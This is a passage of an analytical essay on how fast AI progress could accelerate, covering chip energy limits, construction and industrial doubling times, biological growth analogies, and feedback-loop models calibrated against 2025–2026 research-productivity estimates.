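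Recognising it requires a reliable test that can be run on every attempt, such as a computer check of a proof. Testing a proposal for a better training method requires an experiment, which means queuing for chips again, the effect that a represents. Where only a person can judge the result, human review limits the pace, as it did for the software developers in the previous section.

If new software lets a model do the same work with half the computation, a company can often run the same number of agents faster instead of adding more. The agents then need no more messages for each piece of work, and no more of them will have the same idea at once. For that gain, λ could be close to 1 even in a group that is too large to benefit from another member, provided that experiments and checks speed up as well.

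## Energy, chips and construction time

A company can speed up its experiments only by getting more work out of its chips or by getting more chips. Physics limits how far it can do either, and manufacturing and construction limit how quickly. The size of the possible improvement therefore doesn't determine its speed. A technology with room to improve a millionfold could still take a century to do it.

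### How far chips are from the physical limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

T is the temperature in kelvin, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy. At room temperature the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre.

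NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws up to 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 240 million times Landauer's bound. The comparison is misleading because the bound applies to erasing a single bit, while a floating-point operation multiplies or adds two numbers, which takes hundreds or thousands of transistors and discards many bits. The number of bits discarded depends on the precision of the numbers and the design of the circuit.

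*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the limit for CMOS, the technology used in nearly all present chips. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch during a typical operation. An operation therefore takes at least 30 switches, or up to 3,000 once the circuits that control the chip are included. A transistor also needs more energy than Landauer's bound to switch reliably, because at the bound random heat would keep flipping it. Reliable switching takes between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

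These ranges give a midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule. After adding the energy lost in wires and through leaking current, Ho and colleagues estimate 4.7 × 10¹⁵, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023.

| Event | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at Landauer's bound | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Switching a transistor reliably, at the limit | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ |
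| One 4-bit operation at the estimated CMOS limit | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One 16-bit operation today, arithmetic alone | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| One 16-bit operation today, whole H100 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Fetching one bit from memory today | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

Dividing the H100's figure by the CMOS limit suggests room for a 3,300-fold gain. Most chips could get part of that gain by using less precise numbers, because a 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times as many transistors as a 4-bit one. Excluding that part, the remaining gain is about 200-fold.

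Wires may be harder to improve than transistors. Fetching one bit from memory takes over 30 times as much energy as the arithmetic in a 16-bit operation. The energy needed to charge a centimetre of wire depends on its capacitance, which has barely fallen in the past one or two decades. Spacing the wires further apart would help, but signals would then have further to travel, and even light covers only 16 centimetres in one H100 clock cycle.

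Graphics chips have doubled in efficiency about every 2.7 years, so a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years at that pace. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) predicted that computers would reach Landauer's bound within 15 to 60 years. The 15-year estimate was based on efficiency continuing to double every 1.57 years, as it had since 1946, but progress since 2000 has been slower.

Forethought estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold with present technology, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, and about a millionfold if new hardware approached Landauer's bound. Reversible computers might even get below the bound, because their inputs can be reconstructed from their outputs, so they need not erase any information. Ho and colleagues leave them out because engineers would have to redesign chips substantially.

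So Landauer's bound leaves plenty of room for a takeoff. Even the 200-fold gain would let the electricity that now runs 30,000 AI agents run six million. The bound limits only the amount of computation per joule, not how quickly engineers approach that limit or how many joules a company can buy.

### How long one turn of each loop takes

The generation time depends on which part of an AI system changes. The table combines estimates from Forethought and Ord with information on construction from *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and from the AI company xAI. xAI says it built its first large cluster, Colossus, in 122 days inside an existing factory.

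| What changes | Time for one turn today | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold (prompts and tools) | seconds | Ord |
| Post-training, such as fine-tuning | days to months | Forethought |
| Training a leading model from scratch | about 3 months | Forethought |
| Chip design, from finished design to a stock of chips | many months | Forethought |
| Data centre | 4 months in an existing building | xAI |
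| Large industrial building | 6 months at best, usually 1–2 years | Binder |
| Chip factory | years | Forethought |
| New lithography method (printing circuits on chips) | possibly decades | Ord |

Extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to make today's best chips, is a recent precedent for the last row. Researchers first tried it in the 1980s, and chipmakers began mass production with it only around 2019.

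These are the best empirical lower bounds available, but they describe work that people organise, and AI could reduce them. Binder thinks robots working around the clock could build a factory in three to six months. Some steps are hard to speed up for physical reasons. Refining copper by electrolysis takes about a week because a stronger current makes the metal grow in branches, and a new solar farm can start producing power only in daylight.

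A long construction time also does not set a minimum doubling time, because a company can have many factories under construction at once. Suppose an industry reinvests everything and new capital starts work after a delay T:

dK/dt = a × K(t − T)

If a stock of capital would reproduce itself at a rate a without a construction delay, then with a delay of T its steady growth rate g satisfies g = a × e^(−gT). An industry that could double every year without a delay would take 1.56 years to double with a one-year delay and exactly two years with a two-year delay. An industry that could double every month without a delay would take about five months with a one-year delay, which is still less than half the construction time.

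The delay therefore slows growth most when growth would otherwise be fastest. A fixed delay also rules out a singularity, for the reason given in the section on cycle length. Binder points out that the effective delay is only about half the construction time, because builders use materials gradually until shortly before the factory opens.

### Power for data centres

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues reported in 2025 that the performance of the leading AI clusters had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, while their power use had doubled every year. Performance per watt therefore improved by only about 25% a year, and most of the growth came from building bigger clusters. *From AGI to ASI* finds a similar pattern over the last decade, with computing power per dollar rising about 1.5-fold a year and investment in computing rising about 2.5-fold a year.

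In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. A site that started at one gigawatt and doubled its power use every year would use 1,024 gigawatts after ten years, and would pass the total generating capacity of the United States, about 1,300 gigawatts, during the eleventh year. American power stations don't run at full capacity all the time, and the site would match their average output of about 500 gigawatts after nine years. China has roughly three times the American capacity, which would allow the trend to continue for about another year and a half.

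At the present rate, the site's performance would rise about 9,500-fold over those ten years. Extra power would account for a factor of 1,024 and better efficiency for a factor of only nine. Even if the national grid doubled every four years, the site would need more power than the whole grid supplies in year 14.

Shortages have appeared long before that point. New data centres in some regions wait years for a grid connection, so some companies have installed their own gas turbines. Memory chips have run short because AI companies ordered more than factories could make. A reader of Binder's series suggests memory as a good indicator of what happens when demand speeds up faster than supply. Higher prices eventually bring new factories, but in the meantime a company that wants more computing power mostly has to outbid others, which can speed up that company without speeding up AI research as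 a whole.

### An industry that builds itself

If robots could do all the work, extra output could again produce extra workers, as it did before the demographic transition. Binder (2026) calculates how fast such an economy could grow with 2017 production methods in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns. From these, one can calculate the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Suppose an economy produces only machines that make more machines. If they make new ones at a rate of 80% of the current stock per year, after replacing worn-out ones, and each new machine starts work at once, the stock doubles in about ten months.

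Binder estimates that the whole economy would double in roughly a year. The doubling time stays well under two years when he adds construction delays, and rises to 20 months if people consume half the output. Robots and chips are a small part of the total cost. A $30,000 robot working day and night in place of workers earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* notes that other estimates for full automation are similar, including Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's 2025 estimate for Forethought.

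The choice of fuel makes a larger difference. Building the machinery for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. With solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead, at present costs, the doubling time is closer to two years than one.

Reaching that growth rate would take years, because today's economy makes many consumer goods and services but few of the machine tools that build other machines. Binder expects total output to take several years to double after AI can do all human cognitive work. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, because investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and builders.

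*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) describes the early years in more detail and assumes that people still run the factories.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
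| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |

The figure for humanoids is weak evidence about mass production, since it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Urgent wartime demand can make production grow faster. Growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. Even with government funding, synthetic rubber production still took four years to build up from almost nothing.

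Denain and Rivière find that a new robot factory takes six to nine months at best in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision gears for the joints, and current world production would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think 1.5 to 3 million a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Even at a constant 10 million a year, making a billion robots would take a century.

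### Objections to the one-year doubling time

A reader of the first part of Binder's series argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because the industry is very complex and its equipment takes a long time to deliver. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could start building extra chip capacity early. But he had not studied the question in detail, and he conceded that there might be a hidden bottleneck within one of the broader industries in his model of the transition.

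The objection is stronger for an AI takeoff than for the economy in general, because AI runs on chips. An economy could double its output of steel and robots while chip production lagged, and that would still be an industrial boom. Another reader suggested making more chips with older equipment, which would be much easier to expand than the most advanced lithography. Those chips use more energy for the same work, so this would shift part of the problem to the power supply.

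Binder also calculates what an economy could do, not what it will do. A comment posted alongside Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, accepts that an industrial explosion is possible but says his work contains very little about how likely it is. Governments might restrict robots, or owners might prefer to consume rather than reinvest. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists regulation and production bottlenecks among nine counterarguments to explosive growth. Binder answers that any country that allowed the robots would soon be vastly richer than its neighbours, so a ban would have to hold almost everywhere. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would be permanent, but even a delay of a few years would change the speed of a takeoff.

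### Could industry double in weeks?

With better technology, the doubling time could fall well below a year. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* uses the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy that went into building it, to look for a lower limit. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can grow by at most 10% a day, so it would take at least about a week to double.

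Today's utility-scale solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs a plastic film with a thin layer of light-absorbing material that only has to last one year. With batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, this system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. The doubling time would then be about 7 days if building the factories took no energy, 13 days including the factories, and 16 days when also counting the time to make materials and build plants. With up to 12 days of transport and waiting between steps, the doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month across several versions of the design.

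The energy estimate is fairly robust because it adds up many materials, and iron and aluminium producers already get within about a factor of two of the thermodynamic minimum. The engineering is much less certain. Nobody makes these panels at scale, and one catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. Binder notes that robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar farms and may well take longer to double. Two weeks is therefore a limit set by energy alone, and the real economy would be slower by an unknown amount.

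If output from these panels started at 18 terawatts, the smallest build-out that Binder considers, and doubled every 16 days, the panels would cover all the land on Earth in about four and a half months. After those eight or so doublings, they would supply about 6,000 terawatts, about 330 times the starting output. Supplies of caesium and iodine would become a problem much earlier, at around 100 terawatts, unless engineers found substitutes or extracted iodine from seawater.

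### Lessons from living things

Organisms are the only machines that already build complete copies of themselves. According to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025), the fastest bacteria could double in about 500 seconds, while some in extreme environments take almost 100 million times as long. The fastest algae, which run on sunlight as Binder's solar farms do, double every couple of hours. Physics therefore allows much faster copying than any factory achieves, but algae can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

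Larger organisms usually grow more slowly. Metabolic scaling theory, as *Biological scaling in green algae* summarises it, attributes this to how bodies distribute energy. An animal's energy use rises as its mass to the power of 3/4. Each gram of a larger animal therefore gets less energy, in proportion to mass to the power of −1/4, and the growth rate should fall by the same power. If factories followed this rule, a giant industrial complex would grow far more slowly than a bacterium simply because it is larger.

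Measured growth rates fit the rule poorly. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes, 2022) collects maximum growth rates for 934 kinds of organism. Among organisms with complex cells that eat other organisms, growth rate falls with size, with an exponent of about −0.2. Among those that live on light, the exponent is only about −0.07. Bacteria that live on ready-made food grow faster when they are larger, with an exponent of about 0.29. *Are All Species Created Equal?* also finds no quarter-power scaling of generation time in birds and mammals.

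A bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹² grams, and an industrial complex might weigh a million tonnes, or 10¹² grams. Over that range, small differences in the exponent greatly change the extrapolated doubling time. The table starts from a bacterium that doubles in 500 seconds. Its last exponent describes the upper edge that Lynch and colleagues drew for the data on complex-celled organisms that eat others.

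| Exponent of growth rate | Doubling time of a million-tonne complex |
|---|---|
| −0.25 (metabolic theory) | 16 years |
| −0.2 (average of the measured groups) | 1 year |
| −0.15 (upper edge of the data) | 23 days |

The method can give anything from three weeks to 16 years, so the match between the middle row and Binder's estimate doesn't support that estimate. The cause of the slowdown also may not apply to factories. Lynch and colleagues suspect that it is partly genetic. Larger organisms have smaller populations, in which natural selection is too weak to remove mutations that slightly slow growth. Engineers can remove small faults from a design even when there are few factories. An industry can also expand by building more units of the same size, so it need not grow like a single large organism.

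Heat does not obviously set a speed limit either. The physicist Jeremy England derived a relation between the heat a self-replicating system releases and its rates of growth and decay, which many readers took as a bound on those rates. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) argues that no bound of this form can apply to self-replicating systems. Energy supply still limits growth, as the payback time shows, but that limit depends on the design.

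### What this leaves for software, chip technology and chip production

Software has the most room to improve and the shortest improvement cycles. Forethought estimates that AI software could become about 10¹² times as efficient, which is 40 doublings. The estimate is very uncertain. It assumes that the first AI as capable as top human experts would need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses to learn, and that software could eventually become ten million times as efficient as the brain. A thousandfold gain would take only ten of those doublings. With three-month training runs, that gain would take two and a half years if each run doubled efficiency, or about ten months if each run improved it eightfold. Neither case requires a new building, but a shortage of chips for experiments could slow both.

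Forethought puts the theoretical top speed of AI progress at about one doubling of effective computing power a day. At that pace, software improvements would use up all 40 doublings in 40 days, less than half the time a training run takes now.

Chip technology has room for seven or eight doublings with present methods and about 20 before it nears Landauer's bound. A better design takes time to have its full effect because old chips stay in use. If the stock of chips doubles every year and each new chip is twice as powerful as an old one, the average chip is 1.5 times as powerful a year after the new design goes on sale. Even if AI could design a chip in an afternoon, repeatedly improving chips would take years to produce a hundredfold gain, and larger gains might have to wait for a new way of making chips.

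Chip production starts slowest. Forethought thinks it could grow about 100,000-fold (about 17 doublings) with energy captured on Earth, and by a further factor of a billion if industry could capture all the Sun's output. At one doubling a year, those 17 doublings would take 17 years, after several years of building the first automated factories. If chip factories could copy themselves as fast as Binder's solar farms, doubling every 16 days, the same growth would take nine months, but nothing in the present industry comes close to that speed. A software explosion that lasted a year would probably be over before a chip factory whose construction began on the first day had made any chips.

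## Whether the feedback loops are strong enough to sustain acceleration

Software, chip technology and chip production also speed one another up. Better AI software can design better chips, better chips can run more AI researchers, and a company with better AI to sell can afford more of both. This kind of feedback isn't new. Chan and colleagues mention chips that power the tools for designing the next chips. But because the loops feed one another, AI progress could keep accelerating even if no loop were strong enough by itself.

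### How separate loops combine

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a network of arrows, each with an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if 1% more efficient software makes AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up discovery by 0.5%, the loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If any step has an elasticity near zero, the loop has almost no effect, however strong the other steps are.

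The strengths of separate feedback loops add together. Existing software also affects further progress directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β in Jones's equation. If that elasticity is 0.7 and the loop through AI has a strength of 0.4, the growth exponent r is their sum, 1.1. Progress accelerates because r is above 1, even though each loop is well below 1. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the loop through AI has strength λ, so r = 1 + λ − β.

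A single total is no longer enough when several things accumulate at once, because progress in each can speed up the others. The table gives invented elasticities for software and chips. Speed here means the amount gained per year, not the percentage gain.

| | If software is 1% better | If chips are 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress rises by | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Speed of chip progress rises by | 0.5% | 0.5% |

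If software and chips both get 1% better, the amount each improves per year also rises by 1%, which is just enough to keep its percentage growth steady. Growth is therefore exponential, even though a 1% improvement in software alone raises software's yearly gain by only 0.6%, and the equivalent figure for chips is only 0.5%.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive the general condition for such networks. Growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of elasticities is above 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the inputs amplify one another as their effects circulate repeatedly through the network. For the table above, it is exactly 1.

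With two inputs, we can check the condition without calculating an eigenvalue. If a and d are the effects of software and chips on themselves, both below 1, and b and c are their effects on each other, acceleration requires

b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

In the table, both sides are 0.2. Increasing the effect of chips on software from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the left side to 0.25 and the eigenvalue to 1.05, so growth accelerates. Without the effect of chips, software progress would slow down, with each doubling taking 32% longer than the last.

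But an eigenvalue of 1.05 changes little for a long time. Each doubling of software eventually takes about 97% as long as the one before, so software has to improve about a millionfold before its doubling time halves. If software starts out doubling every year, it reaches infinity in the equations after about 29 years. We would therefore know very little about the speed of a takeoff if we knew only that the loops had passed the threshold.

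Epidemiologists do a similar calculation for diseases that pass between groups. People with malaria infect mosquitoes and mosquitoes infect people, but neither group infects itself, so the entries for each group's effect on itself are zero. If one person infects ten mosquitoes on average and each mosquito infects 0.2 people, one human case leads to two more, and the disease spreads entirely through the links between the groups.

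AI progress continues on either side of its threshold, whereas an epidemic dies out below its threshold and cases grow exponentially above it. If the eigenvalue is below 1, the percentage growth rate of AI progress falls over time, but it may start very high.

Chemists study a related threshold in autocatalytic networks, which are sets of chemicals that help to produce one another. If A helps to make B and B helps to make C, the reactions depend on an outside supply of A. If C also helps to make A, the network can sustain itself. In a matrix with 1 for each link and 0 elsewhere, adding this last link raises the dominant eigenvalue from 0 to 1. The threshold is less sharp in research because AI can take over part of a step, but a step that still depends entirely on people, such as deciding which experiments to run, has much the same effect as a missing link.

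### If AI did all the software research

Many calculations assume that AI has taken over all software research. Progress then accelerates if the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test, which compares the past growth of algorithmic quality with the growth of the research inputs behind it. The ratio of the two growth rates equals λ/β if progress was steady over the period, but not if it was speeding up or slowing down.

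Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), measuring effort by the number of human researchers in each field. They found that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown. In their model, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create far more advanced AI within months on the same chips. Tadepalli lists their range of estimates beside others.

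| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several fields (Eth and Davidson) | – | 1–4 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most central estimates of the returns to research effort are above 1, but most ranges extend below it. The result also depends on what counts as effort. The staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year after late 2022, and efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year on Tadepalli's central estimate, which gives returns of 1.07 if only staff count. If the computing power for experiments also counts, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year and the returns fall to 0.80. On a fixed stock of chips they would be lower still, because the experiments that contributed to past progress could no longer grow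 in step with the cognitive work.

Davidson and Halperin's model allows chips to vary. Research in each of several sectors can raise productivity in the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. When AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

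The six years are counted from an assumed level of automation, so they do not forecast a date. The simulation is simple and was fitted to trends in AI progress, and some of its inputs are not measurements. According to Tadepalli, the growth rate of 110% a year for software researchers is a figure that makes the calibration work.

A single technology that starts out growing 2.5-fold a year reaches infinity in six years if its growth exponent is 1.18, and in 12 years if the exponent is 1.09. It would be easy to misjudge the loops' combined strength by 0.09. A minimum cycle length would also prevent growth from reaching infinity in finite time, as Ord showed, so it is safer to treat the six years as the time by which growth has become too fast for the model to describe.

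### The strength of the loop today

AI doesn't yet do all the research at any laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- the returns to research,
- the rise in research effort when AI gets one unit more capable,
- the rise in capability when algorithms get more efficient.

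One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It sets the returns to research at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. Comparing models of different sizes suggests that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. Acceleration then requires each point to raise research effort by about 15%, because seven such increases roughly triple the effort, as the next tripling of efficiency requires.

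Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between those two releases, engineers at Anthropic said in a company survey that Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which puts the loop's strength at a little under 0.6.

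This estimate is easy to move in either direction. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Gain in research per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% |
| Human labour makes up a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 17% | 15% |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 9% | 18% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 9% | 7% |

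The second row matters because the engineers reported on their own work, and research also needs computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model. The third row matters because an average over a year or more doesn't show a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing. The data also don't match, because the engineers were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

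The calculation shows that the loop was probably too weak, on average, to sustain acceleration between early 2025 and mid-2026. It is much weaker evidence about the next model. In a research note for METR, two members of the team, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether AI has doubled the laboratories' pace

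The survey of Anthropic's engineers is one of several figures that AI companies published in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues collect most of them:

- Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models from 2025 had managed 50%.
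- OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Anthropic also sorted its AI research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each one. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings.

These figures all suggest that AI is contributing more, but none measures how much faster AI itself improves. Lines of code are a particularly poor measure, because little of the extra code on GitHub led to extra releases. A 100-fold rise in a share is weak evidence if the share began near zero. The rise also adds to the research effort behind any later progress, which lowers the measured returns to research unless progress speeds up too.

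If labour accounts for a third of research effort and computing power stays the same, making every researcher four times as productive raises research effort by roughly 60%. Doubling research effort would take an eightfold productivity gain, and doubling the pace of progress would take an even larger one if λ is below 1. So even if the engineers' estimate were right, it would not show that AI had doubled the company's pace.

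Engineers may also be wrong about how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. A randomised experiment inside an AI laboratory, with some teams using an older model, would be much better evidence.

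### Two conditions for partly automated research

Tadepalli asks whether acceleration could last if AI never takes over quite all the research. In his model, it can last only if efficiency and capability both rise fast enough. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does per chip on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform.

Neither efficiency nor capability gains are enough by themselves to sustain acceleration. If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress. And a company that automates more tasks without getting more work from each chip only spreads the same AI workforce more thinly.

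For a fixed number of researchers and chips, growth keeps accelerating only if both of these numbers are above 1:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

Here η is the percentage rise in AI labour per chip when the technology improves by 1%, and μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do. A low σ makes the capability condition harder to meet.

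Tadepalli can't observe λ, β, η or μ separately, but he can estimate the efficiency and capability returns from growth rates. For the efficiency returns, he divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. For the capability returns, he relies on his estimate of how fast human-only work shrinks as METR's time horizon grows.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
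| Growth of efficiency on fixed tasks | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5–7.5-fold |
| Growth of research staff | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9–3.2-fold |
| Growth of METR's time horizon | 6.9-fold a year | 4.8–10.6-fold |
| Part of that growth due to software | 46% | 31–71% |
| Fall in human-only work per doubling of the horizon | 60% | 30–73% |
| Elasticity of substitution σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The central values give efficiency returns of 1.07 and capability returns of 3.45. Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. The efficiency returns fell between 0.45 and 2.52 in 95% of draws, and the capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22. In 49% of draws, both were above 1 and an explosion followed. Only the capability returns were above 1 in another 37%, only the efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

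Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws, so it is the more likely obstacle. It is also the largest source of uncertainty. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The central estimate for efficiency depends on the weights given to four estimates. Tadepalli gives half the weight to one based on the falling price of running open models, which implies that algorithms cut the computing needed for a fixed result 3.2-fold a year. Three estimates from training share the other half, and one of them is only about 9% a year. If all four counted equally, the efficiency returns would be 0.92 and the central case would fail. With the price estimate alone, they would be 1.36.

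He chose his weights because the price of running a model is closest to what the theory requires. But the estimate based on that price comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half. With a central value this close to 1, the evidence is consistent with a value just above the threshold or just below it.

### Why the calibrations disagree

| | Davidson and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
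|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Higher output pays for more research | Fixed researchers and chips | Fixed researchers and chips |
| AI's part in research | All of software research and 5% elsewhere | As engineers reported in 2026 | A growing share, never quite all |
| Measure of capability | Share of work automated, by assumption | Score on an index | Share of tasks AI can perform |
| Progress in algorithms | Fitted to recent trends | Threefold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
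| Result | Singularity within six years | Below the threshold so far | Explosion in 49% of draws |

Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at 1, close to Tadepalli's 1.07, but they disagree with him about how much a gain in efficiency increases research. In Tadepalli's model, doubling efficiency doubles AI labour, which eventually doubles research output if capability keeps up. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that doubling efficiency currently raises research effort only about 1.5-fold, because research still depends heavily on people and experiments.

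One calculation describes the loop now, and the other describes where it would end up if recent trends continued. They can both be right, because the loop could be too weak in 2026 and strong enough a few years later, once AI does more of the work. Davidson and colleagues start from when that has already happened in software, and they add chips and money, so it isn't surprising that their result is the most explosive.

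Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli also use the word "capability" differently. If a new model writes better code than the last one for the same cost, it scores higher on the index, and Cunningham and colleagues count this as a gain in capability. Tadepalli counts it as a gain in efficiency, because AI could already write code. He would even count an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as more efficient rather than more capable. His capability returns of 3.45 are therefore no reason to raise the 9% in the other calculation.

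The rate of algorithmic progress is the hardest input to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and the highest would be enough by itself to put today's loop above their threshold. The estimates differ partly because some algorithmic gains depend on training larger models, which a fixed stock of chips limits. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but almost all of it came from changes that help more as models get larger. Only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of size, which gives the estimate of 9% a year.

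If companies stopped building larger training runs, gains that depend on size might stop too. Past progress would then greatly overstate what AI could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful reading, in which researchers found methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips every year. Researchers who expected no more chips would look for different methods, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has tested how far that search would get, and the result could determine whether software alone can sustain a takeoff.

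### Accelerations that stall

These conditions all describe elasticities at one moment or in a distant limit. Between those points, a loop can cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues think AI's uneven abilities make such growth spurts likely.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. At first, making that process 1% more efficient makes training as a whole about 0.5% more efficient. After a tenfold improvement, the process takes a tenth as much computing power as before, so another 1% gain makes training less than 0.1% more efficient. Progress may accelerate at the start, but by Amdahl's law the total gain can't exceed twofold.

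Some improvements also have a low upper limit. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making existing programs run faster. Testing changes to a model's basic design takes far more, so these changes could become the bottleneck.

METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of computing. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, judging by interviews with contributors, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a single task, but it is what one would expect if AI quickly exhausts the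 easy improvements and then gains little from searching longer.

An acceleration could also remain narrow. AI might keep getting better at shortening training runs and raising benchmark scores without improving much at work that is harder to check. Software efficiency could then accelerate for years with little effect on the economy. But such an AI might discover a method that helps it learn from very little data, which would quickly broaden its progress.

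The economic loop from better AI to more chips can stall for non-technical reasons. AI companies fund research mainly with investors' money, so the loop depends on investors' expectations as well as on revenue. It also depends on permission to build data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

### The objection of false precision

A sceptic could accept every equation above and still object that the models produce precise figures from guesses. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, and the fourfold gain is an opinion from a survey, yet a figure such as 49% looks like a measurement. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* makes the related criticism that the usual growth law gives a date for the singularity but no estimate of how uncertain that date is.

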